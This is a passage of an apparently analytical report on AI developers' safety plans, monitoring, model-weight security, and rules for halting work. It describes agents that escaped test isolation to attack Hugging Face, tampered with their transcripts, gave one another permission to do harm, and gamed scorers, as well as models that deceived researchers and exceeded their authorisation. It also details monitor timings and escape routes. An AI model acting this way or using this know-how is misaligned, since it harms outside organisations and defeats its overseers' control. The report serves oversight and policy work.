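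| Evidence | Security staff with the same access as M rarely managed to do serious damage |
| The case lapses if | The developer retrains M or gives it new tools, M's reasoning becomes harder to read, the monitors miss a real attempt, or 90 days pass |

Multiplying the three probabilities gives 0.05 × 0.10 × 0.10 = 0.0005, or 1 in 2,000, which is within the limit.

The weakest premise, which the table doesn't state, is that M's written reasoning would reveal an attempt at subversion. The monitors depend on this, and so does the first step, because the clean records from the earlier trial mean little if M can hide what it is doing. If M can hide its intentions, and the true figures for the first two steps are therefore 20% and 60%, the risk rises to 1.2%, or 12 times the limit, even though the evidence is the same. A reviewer should therefore look for premises that support several steps at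 once before worrying about the exact percentages.

Outsiders will soon examine similar premises at OpenAI. In November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive their developers. thezvi reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that six people from Apollo will spend four months there. They will assess whether training encouraged subversion, whether tests can provoke it, whether models have attempted it during internal use, and whether it would be visible in their reasoning. OpenAI can redact confidential evidence, but it can't remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. If subversion would not be visible in the models' reasoning, it will also be hard to show that they have not attempted it.

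### Published technical plans

A safety case covers one use of one system. Developers also need a plan for getting from today's models to human-level ones while still having good arguments that each new model is safe.

Google DeepMind's approach to technical AGI safety, published in April 2025, concentrates on misuse and misalignment and largely sets aside harms that arise from the interaction of many people and organisations. It proposes two lines of defence against misalignment. One is to train the model well, partly by having AI help people judge work that they couldn't judge alone. The other is to restrict and monitor the model as if it were an employee who might be a spy, so that a failure of training doesn't become a disaster. Google DeepMind assumes that AI will improve without large sudden jumps relative to the effort going into it, which would let researchers try out each method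 on a slightly weaker model first, though they might have only weeks to do so during an intelligence explosion.

In January 2025, Marius Hobbhahn, who leads Apollo Research, published a plan for a more hurried situation. He imagined a company that expects to build AGI by 2027 and will accept a delay of at most three months. He assumed that there would be no major breakthrough in alignment, so researchers would have to work with roughly the methods they already had.

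Hobbhahn set two minimum goals for the first AI that greatly speeds up safety research. It must not be secretly working against its developers, and nobody must be able to steal it. The company would then use that AI to do a century's worth of safety research in under a year, and apply the results to the next system. To reach the two goals, the company would keep the model's reasoning readable, monitor it closely, and develop safeguards that still work if the reasoning becomes unreadable. It would also study how scheming arises, improve its tests and tighten its security. Hobbhahn gave lower priority to basic research such as interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, because he thought it too risky to bet on in so little time.

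Hobbhahn presented all this as a rough minimum and hoped that companies had better plans. One reader objected that he had exaggerated how badly things would go if a company left out any of the essential measures. He agreed, and explained that leaving one out would mean more risk than he thought anyone should accept. Another reader asked what would stop a rival from building an unsafe system a few weeks later. The plan does not address this problem well, because making one company's model safe does not make other companies' models safe.

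Redwood Research's *Planning for extreme AI risks*, from the same month, describes an imagined developer called Magma. Until AI starts to accelerate AI research substantially, Magma keeps up with its rivals and puts most of its safety effort into preparation. After that, it mainly aims to hand safety research over to AI systems it trusts enough to replace the human researchers. If it can't, it may seek a long pause that other developers join, or give up its own place at the frontier. Few companies would willingly give up their place, which is a good reason to discuss that option before they have a dangerous model and a share price to protect.

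The most important objection to Hobbhahn's plan is that it leaves governments out. One reply accepted that governments might well react too late, but pointed out that by building this assumption into the plan, Hobbhahn had excluded work that could help them react in time. A plan focused on governments would include demonstrations of dangerous abilities and rehearsed briefings for senior officials. It would also include proposals, prepared before anyone asked for them, for a joint national project and for checking compliance with international rules. Finally, it would cover what the other companies should do if one of them got far ahead.

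Later events give the reply some support. OpenAI described its November agreements with outside assessors as part of its commitments under the White House Accord, so government involvement may already have changed what a developer does. But the evidence is weak, since Altman had promised outside evaluators, with more access, before the accord existed, as thezvi notes.

All of these plans depend on monitoring, and Hobbhahn's and Redwood's also depend heavily on AI that can do safety research. There is now evidence of how both perform in practice.

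### Reading a model's reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and a monitor can check it for signs of mistakes or unsafe behaviour. OpenAI uses the term "monitorability" for how reliably monitors can detect these problems from a model's reasoning and actions. For example, a model that writes "I'll fake this result" before faking it is more monitorable than one that fakes it without saying so.

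OpenAI monitors its model's internal activity as well as its written reasoning. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), its system first checks patterns in the internal activity at every token, then passes possible problems to other AI systems, which examine the model's reasoning and tool use. People deal with the serious cases. OpenAI estimates that this adds 20% to the computing cost of the activity it monitors, which is a lot of money at its scale but modest if the alternative is to stop using the model.

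Developers can accidentally make a model's reasoning unreliable as evidence. If the automated graders used in training see the reasoning and penalise suspicious passages, the model may learn to write innocent-looking reasoning while still misbehaving. Under its guidelines, OpenAI therefore hides the reasoning from those graders.

OpenAI also finds that monitoring gets harder as models become more capable. InfoCom reports that OpenAI wants monitorability to be the main test for passing the first of its proposed capability limits. This is a sensible place to start, because a developer that can't monitor its models will struggle to support most of its other claims about them. But a model that hides its reasoning well could also look easy to monitor. Testers therefore need cases where other evidence shows what the model did, so they can count how often its reasoning revealed it.

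Another objection is that detecting a harmful action does not prevent it. OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of a concern surfacing. If staff cannot establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity. An agent could therefore have an hour to act, and it can delete files or send out a password in seconds.

This objection is weaker when harm takes longer. OpenAI ran the records of the Hugging Face break-in through its new monitoring system, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. The system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their isolated environment, and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. Staff who acted on that alert could almost certainly have prevented the breach. But OpenAI had already studied the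 incident when it built the system, so this was a fairly easy test.

A real incident in September is better evidence. A model in training found a way onto the internet, the system flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. OpenAI has since added a central control that can stop a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order. Raj reports that all requests for output are also refused if the control fails.

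Most of the delay therefore comes before anyone gives the order. A plan can deal with this by sorting actions by how fast they do harm. For slow harms, an alarm and a quick stop may be enough. If a model could do something in seconds that nobody could undo, the system should hold the action until a monitor or a person approves it. Waiting for approval slows the work, so developers will be tempted to keep the list of actions that need it short.

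### Using AI to do safety research

If AI can speed up the research that makes models more dangerous, it might also speed up safety research. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested this at Anthropic with agents based on Claude Opus 4.8, on ten failures that researchers can already measure, including deception, flattery of users, power seeking and compliance with jailbreaks.

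For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, wrote a short paper about it before seeing any results, and trained a small model for about 30 minutes. A separate system then scored the model on three to five tests and rejected the model if its general abilities had clearly got worse. The agents could see one another's results and build on them.

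The score on each test was the share of the gap that the new method closed between the original model and a perfect result. Chen and colleagues combined the scores with a geometric mean, which is lower than the ordinary average when progress is uneven. If a method closes 81% of the gap on one test and 1% on another, the ordinary average is 41%, but the geometric mean is 9%.

The agents found methods that improved all ten behaviours. The improvements carried over to a test the agents had never seen, and to models up to 4.7 times larger. Much of the problem could remain, though. In two runs on flattery, the agents closed only 23% and 29% of the gap.

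Chen and colleagues also gave 28 experienced safety researchers up to eight hours each to propose ideas for seven of the ten failures. The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison was very uneven. The agents could test a method, learn from the result and try again, and their best score was the highest of roughly 150, whereas the researchers had no chance to improve their ideas after submitting them. The result is good evidence that agents are useful for trying many ideas cheaply, but it doesn't show that they are better researchers than people.

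The difference in cost is still large enough to matter. Each agent cost about $4 an hour to run, so running five for the full 48 hours cost about $960, plus the computing time for training. One researcher working for eight hours at the study's rate of $150 an hour cost $1,200.

A smaller experiment came closer to what a developer would need when building a system more capable than its existing ones. Claude Sonnet 5 designed training data for an early version of the slightly stronger Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, that version scored 65% on an alignment audit, compared with 72% for the model Anthropic released. But the audit covered only the ten chosen failures, and the early version had already received some alignment training.

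The study doesn't show that AI can solve the alignment problems that matter most for AGI. Its agents had a score to improve, but nobody has a reliable score for failures that haven't appeared yet or for whether a model is secretly waiting for a chance to act. Chen and colleagues also didn't check whether the improvements survive extensive further training on other tasks. They expect progress to slow for failures that show up only over days of work, since an agent can't test hundreds of ideas if each test takes a week. Capabilities research often gets feedback sooner, so safety research could fall behind even while AI speeds up both.

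Monitors also caught agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. Most of these agents resubmitted the same method in the hope of a lucky score, but eight tried to mislead the automated reviewer about what they were doing. None of the methods that the study reported came from cheating. The true rate of cheating may be higher, because the monitors could have missed some cases and Claude Opus 4.8 both did the research and confirmed the suspected cases. Chen and colleagues warn that their agents weren't trying very hard to avoid detection, and another model might try harder.

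Honest agents could also get things wrong. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, worry about research that looks convincing but contains errors that neither people nor AI notice. A developer that accepts a flawed solution may build the next system, confident that it is safe, whereas one that finds no solution at least knows that it has failed. The danger is greatest in work that calls for judgement, such as deciding whether a collection of experiments shows that a model is trustworthy.

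Adding more AI reviewers may not catch many more errors. If three independent reviewers each miss an error 20% of the time, all three will miss it in 0.8% of cases. If they are copies of one model with the same blind spot, they could all miss it in 20% of cases. Planting known errors in the research would show how often the reviewers miss the same ones.

People would also need to check some of the work, and they would quickly become the bottleneck. At an hour per method, one person would take about 40 working weeks to read all 1,601 methods in Anthropic's study. A random sample of 60 would take a week and a half. If the reader found no serious errors in the sample, the developer could be 95% confident that fewer than about 5% of the methods contained a serious error that the reader would recognise. The developer would learn almost nothing from the sample about errors that the reader would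 not recognise.

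## Securing models and governing their use inside the company

Internal deployment is the use of a model by the developer's own staff. The model writes code, runs experiments and may help train its successor. This work brings it close to the company's most valuable software and largest supply of computing power, a kind of access that customers never give a model.

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) lists several ways an AGI project could end in catastrophe before it releases a model. Someone could steal the model, employees could misuse it, or it could speed up research until nobody could follow what it was doing. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) describes a model more capable than Claude Mythos 5 that Anthropic has no plans to sell, so safeguards that start at release would not apply to it.

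Developers can also more easily forget safeguards when no customer is involved. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic introduced filters against biological weapons for its released models in May 2025, but the filters did not cover its contractors' chats from then until April 2026.

A plan for internal use has to protect the model from theft, limit what it can access, and require someone to review what it does. It also has to specify which research decisions the model may make and give staff a safe way to report problems. OpenAI fell short on several of these requirements in the summer of 2026.

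### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. It ran them as agents on separate tasks, with the usual safeguards off and supposedly no way to contact one another. Most of the problems came from an internal model that OpenAI never intended to release.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt examined the episode for METR and Redwood Research in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They found that about 1,200 agents had improvised a message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files in under six days. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI's technical report adds that agents ran their own code in 41 of Hugging Face's production server processes and downloaded four private code repositories.

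The agents did this damage only to pass a test. Many had tasks that were impossible to solve, and they were looking for a way to cheat. OpenAI attributes the attack largely to a search for solutions, while Wijk and colleagues think the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked. The agents assumed that the scorer would check whether they had found the answer by the intended method. It did not, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

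| Date in 2026 | What happened | What a plan should have provided |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team saw an agent using a message board, and saw forbidden internet access | A route from that team to someone who could act |
| June 27 | A security alert led staff to the message board; on-call staff advised that the test need not stop | A rule that such an alert stops the test |
| July 4–7 | Agents' activity crashed a shared service; OpenAI repaired it and resumed testing | A review of the agents' behaviour before any restart |
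| July 11–13 | Agents broke into Hugging Face's production systems | Live monitoring of the test |
| July 16 | Hugging Face disclosed the attack | Detection by the developer before the victim |
| July 19–20 | An alert about OpenAI's own systems led it to connect its agents to the attack | Records that link an agent's actions to outside targets |

OpenAI therefore had two weeks between the June alert and the attack. After Hugging Face disclosed the attack, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Three days later, OpenAI discovered that its own agents were probably responsible, and it said so publicly on July 21.

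The three outside investigators spent six days at OpenAI and received more than a thousand transcripts. Their inquiry was valuable, but it did not examine the earlier training incidents or OpenAI's response, so the account of the missed warnings comes from OpenAI itself. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR has since asked for much deeper access in such cases, including the chance to run the models involved and search their training data.

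### Protecting the weights

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training. Anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer's filters or monitoring, for a tiny fraction of the training cost. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024), which draws on interviews with 32 experts, defines five levels of protection, each meant to stop a stronger attacker than the last.

| Security level | Attackers it should stop |
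|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professional criminals looking for an easy target |
| 3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| 4 | Ordinary operations by leading state cyber agencies |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states |

Model weights are large, so a company can make them slow to steal by limiting outgoing traffic. A thief with a connection of 10 gigabits per second could copy a two-terabyte model in about 27 minutes. If the company limits all traffic leaving the data centre to 10 megabits per second, the same theft takes more than 18 days, which gives the security team a good chance of noticing. The limit is practical because answers to users are small, though it would frustrate researchers who often move large files.

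Outsiders can't easily tell which security level a company has reached. The speaker in *Security*, a 2025 talk on protecting data centres and weights, said this information wasn't public and could only estimate it. The repairs made in 2026 are a better guide. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that a project begun in April cut the number of people and programs with standing access to systems holding weights, and made the company's computing clusters block outgoing traffic by default. At OpenAI, agents gained administrator access to a research cluster on July 19. It seems that neither company could have stopped a determined state from taking its weights, though this evidence doesn't prove that an outsider could have done so.

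*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) focuses on the parts of level 5 that a company has to plan years ahead, such as new buildings and special hardware. The 2025 talk mentioned an aim of making level 5 possible within three years, or by about mid-2028. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) is more optimistic about facilities that run finished models for uses such as national security. It proposes level 5 versions that companies could build now with proven technology, including devices that let data travel in only one direction. A research cluster is harder to seal, because people and AI agents constantly change the code that runs there.

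A company that orders a secure building only after it has a dangerous model will get the building years too late. Google DeepMind recommends security level 4 for AI that fully automates its research, and the AI Futures Project forecasts that some company could have such a system in 2027.

There is also no settled standard to build to. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a study based on input from 21 experts, found none specific to AI data centres. Drafts have since appeared, and a July 2026 workshop at the US standards agency, NIST (2026), included talks on a RAND standard for level 3, the new one for level 5 and a framework from the government's own AI testers. Until one of these is final, companies that claim "level 3" security on their websites are using their own interpretation of the term.

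Even perfect protection of the weights would not stop research ideas from leaking. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out that somebody can pass on an idea in a short conversation or pick it up from a glance at a screen. A rival that learned the right idea might build a similar model without stealing the weights. RAND's 2024 scale also covers only theft, so a company could keep every foreign agency out and still let its own model attack somebody else, as OpenAI did.

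### Limiting what a model can reach

OpenAI's agents had no direct internet connection, but they could use a shared internal service for installing software that had one. The agents found previously unknown flaws in the service and used it to exchange messages and reach the internet. Besides listing what a model may use, the security team therefore needs to know what each permitted service can reach, and to assume that a capable model may take that service over.

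OpenAI has since removed the shared service from that research environment and put two separate layers of network controls around risky work. In principle, an agent that breaks through one layer would still face the other. OpenAI also uses its own models to attack these controls, since an unrelated change can create a vulnerability in them.

On July 30, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems in three cases during cyber tests, and it later found a fourth. An outside partner had built the tests, and a mistake in its set-up gave the models internet access, although they had been told they had none. In the worst case, Mythos 5 published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed, then used a password leaked from one of those systems to enter a security company's database.

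Anthropic first described these cases as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. It took a less charitable view of the models after rerunning parts of the incidents with altered evidence. Mythos 5 still attacked when the evidence made a simulation less likely, and stopped only when the evidence clearly showed that it was not in one.

Anthropic now asks outside testers who run its models without cyber safeguards to check that the test environment is isolated before every evaluation. Before the evaluation begins, they should also let the model try to escape under close supervision and confirm that each task can be solved. The prompt should instruct the model to stay off the internet instead of telling it there is no internet, since a false statement gives the model reason to doubt what it sees.

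The advice about solvable tasks addresses a large part of the problem. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test (22%), and that these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. But testers can't remove every unsolved task, because a test of frontier capabilities has to include problems that no model has solved. OpenAI is therefore also training its models to report when a task seems broken and stop working on it.

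Testers need the cyber filters off but can leave other safeguards on. OpenAI found that running its models with ChatGPT's standard instructions and supporting software could reduce their tendency to attack infrastructure outside the test more than a hundredfold. Those instructions might slightly lower the measured ability, so testers could use them for most attempts and run the rest only on the most isolated machines.

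Anthropic believes its incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been closed as intended, which is probably right. But OpenAI's environment was also meant to be closed, and the agents opened it. Researchers quoted in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) expect better security controls alone to fail as agents improve. Isolation gives developers time to notice that a model is misbehaving, so they also have to watch for misbehavior.

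### Logging and reviewing what models do

Before the incident, OpenAI monitored the reasoning of many models in training and of most internal coding agents, but not of the agents in this test. Anthropic had a similar gap, since it watched some risky evaluations live but usually reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. Both companies had put their monitoring where they expected trouble. A simpler rule is to monitor a model whenever it has tools and require a signature for any exception. For models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI now requires monitoring of all training and testing that involves tools.

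Records are useful only if someone searches them. Anthropic began its search on July 23, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, according to a letter from Rep. Casar's office in the US Congress. The office complains in the letter that the earliest incident had gone unnoticed for about three months. The fourth case turned out to date from January, so it had gone unnoticed for about seven months. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and missed it. A second search covered 481 million. An automated filter passed 9.2 million of those to Claude for closer reading, and the search found nothing else as serious.

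An agent may also be able to alter the record of its actions. Wijk and colleagues found that at least 20% of the agents they studied showed clear interest in tampering with their own transcripts. In about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, agents had disguised some of their actions, though only on a small scale. The agents were trying to fool the scorer rather than people, but an investigator reading the transcript would see the same false entries. A developer should therefore have the network or the host machine keep a second record that the agent can't write to.

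A model's reasoning can mislead a monitor that reads it. Anthropic's new after-the-fact monitors missed the Mythos 5 incident when run on it, because the model's claims about a simulation convinced them too. Anthropic's live monitors, which block attempts to leave the test environment before they are carried out, caught this behaviour. A monitor should be able to flag an action, such as an unexpected connection to the internet, however convincing the model's explanation is.

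The people who received the June 27 alert understood roughly what was going on but let the test continue, a failure that no monitor can fix. OpenAI is now writing down which kinds of behaviour staff must escalate, who can stop a run and who can approve a restart. Any on-call engineer should be able to stop a test without asking permission, while a restart should need approval from someone senior who has read what the agents did. A needless stop wastes a few hours of computing, which is far less than OpenAI lost by letting the test continue.

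### Deciding what AI may decide

As models take over more research, people need to choose which decisions to keep making themselves. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes that a board set firm limits on AI systems' authority, and that oversight increase as AI speeds up the work. She was writing about a single project run by the US government, but a company could use the same idea. The limits below are invented.

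| Decision | What AI may do | Who approves |
|---|---|---|
| Small experiments within an agreed budget | Decide and carry out | Nobody in advance; a researcher reads a sample each week |
| Data, rewards or tests used to train the next model | Propose | A researcher and a reviewer from another team |
| Start or enlargement of a major training run | Propose | Senior leaders, on the basis of a safety case |
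| Changes to monitors, logs, passwords or network access | Report a fault | The security lead, whose staff make the change |

The last row is the strictest because a model that can change its own monitoring can bypass all the other limits. The second row matters because errors there can pass into the next model. In February 2026, Anthropic discarded three days of training for Mythos Preview after the model showed signs of gaming its rewards. During a later freeze, the company flagged more than 10% of its production training environments for problems such as broken tasks or rewards a model could game.

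Approval must also come from someone entitled to give it. During the Hugging Face attack, one agent hesitated because it had no permission to harm an outside company. Another agent posted a message telling it to go ahead, with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent did so. A written rule requiring human approval offers little protection if a model can treat another model's message as permission. The software should block restricted actions until a named person approves them through a channel that no agent can write to.

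Human review of AI decisions takes staff. Suppose AI systems make 2,000 research decisions a day, and 5% of them need human review. At 15 minutes each, those 100 decisions take 25 hours, or a day's work for just over three people. If AI then speeds up the research tenfold, the company needs about 31 people to spend the same time on each decision. It will be tempted to keep the original three and have them spend a minute and a half on each. A board can spot this by looking at the average time per approval. Anthropic has already had a milder version of this problem, when human reviewers dismissed some correctly flagged training environments as false alarms.

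### Protecting staff who report problems

The people who work directly with a model will usually be the first to see that something is wrong. At OpenAI, one team saw the forbidden internet access in late May, but in early July the leaders responsible for responding to incidents did not understand the significance of the message board. The company seems to have had no reliable way to get the warning to the people who needed it, though nothing in its account suggests that anyone silenced the team.

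Hastings-Woodhouse recommends a channel that must resolve employees' concerns rather than just record them, with a representative who can argue the case so that the employee stays anonymous. For urgent warnings, she points to a system that US agencies introduced in 1959 to send critical intelligence to the White House. In its first year, it cut delivery time from nine and a half hours to under one. A developer could require a written answer to any safety concern within two days, and send the concern to the board's safety committee if the employee isn't satisfied.

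Legal protection for whistleblowers matters more when the company's leaders are the problem, for example because they have hidden a test result to avoid delaying a release. American law for government contractors protects people who disclose a "substantial and specific danger", but an engineer who suspects that a model is deceiving its testers may not be able to show anything that definite. Hastings-Woodhouse therefore suggests protecting anyone who reasonably believes that speaking up would make a catastrophe less likely. This would lead to more false alarms and some disclosures of trade secrets, so it makes sense to protect reports to a regulator more broadly than reports to the press.

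### What the changes cost

OpenAI says that its new controls brought "significant cost and delays to frontier research", but gives no total. Its two-week pause in some training attracted the most attention, but monitoring could well slow research more over a year. At OpenAI's estimated overhead of 20%, a company with a fixed supply of chips that monitors half its computing can do about 9% less work, which is equivalent to losing almost five weeks a year.

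Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and paused work on most new features. If each engineer spent three months on this, the total was about 38 engineer-years. Researchers also moved from training to this work, and the company froze changes to its training environments for about a month. Most of this happened before the July incidents. After them, Anthropic stopped outside cyber tests of unreleased models and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

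A company that accepts these costs will lose ground to any rival that doesn't, at least until the rival has an incident of its own. But doing nothing can be expensive too. Monitoring the July tests from the start would have added perhaps a fifth to their computing bill. Instead, OpenAI had to rebuild a compromised cluster, lock away a family of models and check its research workloads one by one before they could resume. It moved its safety and alignment work into the new environments first, which delayed much of its other research.

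## Deciding when to slow down or stop

A developer that stops a single test loses a few hours of computing, but stopping a frontier training run, or taking a model away from the researchers who rely on it, can set the developer back by weeks while rivals carry on. The people who can order such a halt also tend to have the most to lose from it, so a plan should set the terms for halting in advance.

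### What a rule for halting has to settle

Safety frameworks mostly use capability thresholds as triggers, but most halts in 2026 followed incidents. In its technical report on the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have led to a faster response. A rule that automatically stopped a test after forbidden internet access would have applied in late May, about six weeks before the attack.

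Somebody must also be able to order a halt over the chief executive's objection, or the rule will work only when the chief executive agrees with it. The Future of Life Institute found it unclear whether any body inside Google DeepMind could stop a release independently of its executives, and OpenAI's leaders can overrule their safety advisers. One solution is to let the chief safety officer order a halt of up to 14 days on her own authority, which only the board's safety committee could extend. She could then act on a suspicion, since a mistake would cause a delay of two weeks at most. The chief executive shouldn't be able to dismiss her without the committee's consent.

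The rule then has to specify whether to stop release, internal use or training. Holding back a release protects against misuse by outsiders, but the company can still use the model internally. Ending internal use protects against a model that might sabotage research or escape. Halting training prevents the development of a more capable model but doesn't reduce the risks from the existing one.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document from May 2026 written to comply with Californian and European law, is much clearer about release than about training. OpenAI won't deploy a model whose remaining risk is above an acceptable level. It may approve further development and internal use when the risk is acceptable, but the framework doesn't explicitly require it to stop training when the risk is too high. The highest tier for loss of control describes a model so stealthy that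 monitoring can't reliably rule out that it is evading human control. Such a model would be an excellent reason to stop training, but OpenAI calls most of these tiers exploratory and doesn't require a halt when a model reaches them.

Finally, the rule needs conditions for resuming. A company that writes them during a halt will be tempted to relax them with each expensive week. A developer might adopt three rules like these, with invented numbers:

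| Trigger | What stops | Who can order it | What must be true to resume |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model in training or testing reaches the internet without permission | Every run in the same kind of environment | Any on-call engineer | Another team has attacked the repaired environment for 72 hours with the company's strongest model and failed to get out |
| Monitors miss more than 10% of planted sabotage attempts | All internal use of the model with tools | The chief safety officer for 14 days, then the board's safety committee | The monitors miss no more than 15 of 300 new attempts |
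| A model passes a threshold before its safeguards are ready | Further training and release of that model | The same | An outside reviewer has examined the safety case and the committee accepts it |

### How companies weakened their promises to pause

In 2023, Anthropic promised to hold back a model that lacked adequate safeguards, whatever its rivals did. Google DeepMind's first framework, from May 2024, provided for pausing development or deployment if a model's capabilities outpaced its safeguards, though it also allowed other precautions. Meta's February 2025 framework called for stopping development of models at its highest risk level.

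By the summer of 2026, the Future of Life Institute judged that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause even if competitors didn't, some by making the pledges depend on what competitors do. In April 2025, OpenAI reserved the right to relax its requirements if another developer released a similarly dangerous system without comparable safeguards. It promised to announce any such change and to remain more protective than that developer. Google DeepMind's current framework lets it match other companies' security and doesn't oblige it to stop development. Under Anthropic's February 2026 policy, the pledge to pause applies only in certain competitive situations.

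The companies reasonably fear handing the lead to a less careful rival, but this exception weakens their promise most in a close race, when people would most want a developer to keep it. Each company also judges for itself whether a rival is close enough for the exception to apply. The Institute's reviewers called the changes a "moving goalpost".

One reviewer, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, went further and accused the companies of planning to release systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so". The accusation seems too strong for OpenAI, whose governance framework still bars releases that pose unacceptable risk, although OpenAI decides what is acceptable.

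A company that fears stopping alone could promise to stop if others do. It might name three rivals and commit to a halt once all three have signed the same terms and outside assessors can check compliance. Competitors' behaviour would then be one of the conditions for stopping instead of an excuse to continue. The promise requires little of the company until the rivals sign, so until then it is weak evidence of good intentions.

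### The halts of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic did stop some work in 2026, even after weakening their promises.

| Halt | What stopped | How it ended |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, from July | Work in which frontier models could run code or use internet tools in research clusters; for two weeks, reinforcement learning on models meant for release; its largest planned training run of this kind | Staff cleared workloads one at a time; the largest run restarted on August 28 |
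| Anthropic, July and August | Outside cyber tests of unreleased models, its own tests briefly, and riskier training environments | Outside tests and most training had resumed by August 31; some environments were still closed |
| OpenAI, September | Reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models | Resumed on October 1, after 11 days |
| OpenAI, late September | The release of GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI never released it; GPT-6.2 Astra came out on November 17 |

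OpenAI continued smaller training runs and evaluations during its summer halt, Fortune (2026) reported. It also slowed some work on Astra in August. This may be the first public case of a frontier developer slowing a model specifically over cyber risks, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026).

OpenAI restarted the largest run under new safety and security requirements. Twenty-three days later, another model in training used a configuration error to get onto the internet. OpenAI had cut many connections after July but kept some for measurement, logging and authentication. It later had AI agents attack these services, and the agents found weaknesses in almost every one, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. OpenAI had therefore ended its summer halt with these escape routes still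 open.

OpenAI now trains its frontier models without internet access, which is a much better fix than patching each route to the internet. *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published by OpenAI on October 23, describes the offline environment and the attacks on it. OpenAI's agents found no route to the internet that they could "trivially exploit" while hiding from the company's monitors, as quoted in ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. But difficult routes may remain, and a more capable model might exploit them easily.

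The restart also depended heavily on OpenAI's own judgement. OpenAI resumed training on October 1 but did not announce this until October 23. A day before the announcement, METR and Redwood Research reported flaws they had found in an earlier pilot review, including one that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). A better rule would require outside reviewers to verify such fixes before training restarts.

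Anthropic set more specific conditions. At the end of August, it was keeping some of its riskier training environments closed until a person had reviewed each one, and others until it had an updated classifier, a program that flags bad behaviour. Reuters reported that outside cyber testing had resumed with new safeguards. Anthropic later admitted that its audits before release had not warned it of misalignment this severe. A plan that called for a halt only after a bad audit would therefore not have led to one.

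The GPT-6.1 Astra case was different because OpenAI cancelled a product but kept developing new models. OpenAI said the model was not good enough at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what it had done. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, cites a Wall Street Journal report that the model had also tried to deceive researchers. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports a gap of nearly two months before the replacement. InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) reports that OpenAI widened its monitoring and tightened its filters in response to the new model's risk ratings.

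It is good that OpenAI held GPT-6.1 back, but a model that ignores its instructions is also a poor product, so OpenAI had a commercial reason to wait. A harder test would be a model that customers want and that follows their instructions, but is dangerous if misused. GPT-6 Astra is the closest example, and OpenAI released it with filters after a few weeks of partial pauses.

### How much time one company can buy

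Suppose a developer's nearest rival will reach the developer's present level in L months, and making the next system safe takes S months. If the developer stops alone, it has at most L months before somebody else has an equally dangerous system. If S is greater than L, this happens at least S − L months before the developer finishes the safety work.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimates that open models, whose weights anyone can download, trail the best closed ones by about four months. If the safety work takes a year, a four-month lead runs out eight months before the work is done. The developer's lead over another closed developer may be even smaller. But benchmarks could make open models look closer than they are in practice, which would mean the developer has more time.

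Slowing down instead of stopping doesn't avoid the problem. If the developer continues at a fraction f of its normal speed, its rival catches up after

t = L / (1 − f)

At half speed, a four-month lead lasts eight months. But the developer makes four months' worth of normal progress in that time, so it still gains only four months compared with going at full speed.

The result changes if rivals slow too. A rival that is L months behind and moves at a fraction g of its normal speed needs L/g months to catch up. To give the leader S months for safety work, the rival must therefore slow to at most L/S of its normal speed. For a year of safety work, a rival four months behind would have to slow to a third of its normal speed, and one ten months behind to five sixths. A rival more than a year behind wouldn't have to slow at all. An agreement can therefore leave out many developers at first, as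 long as it includes everyone close to the frontier.

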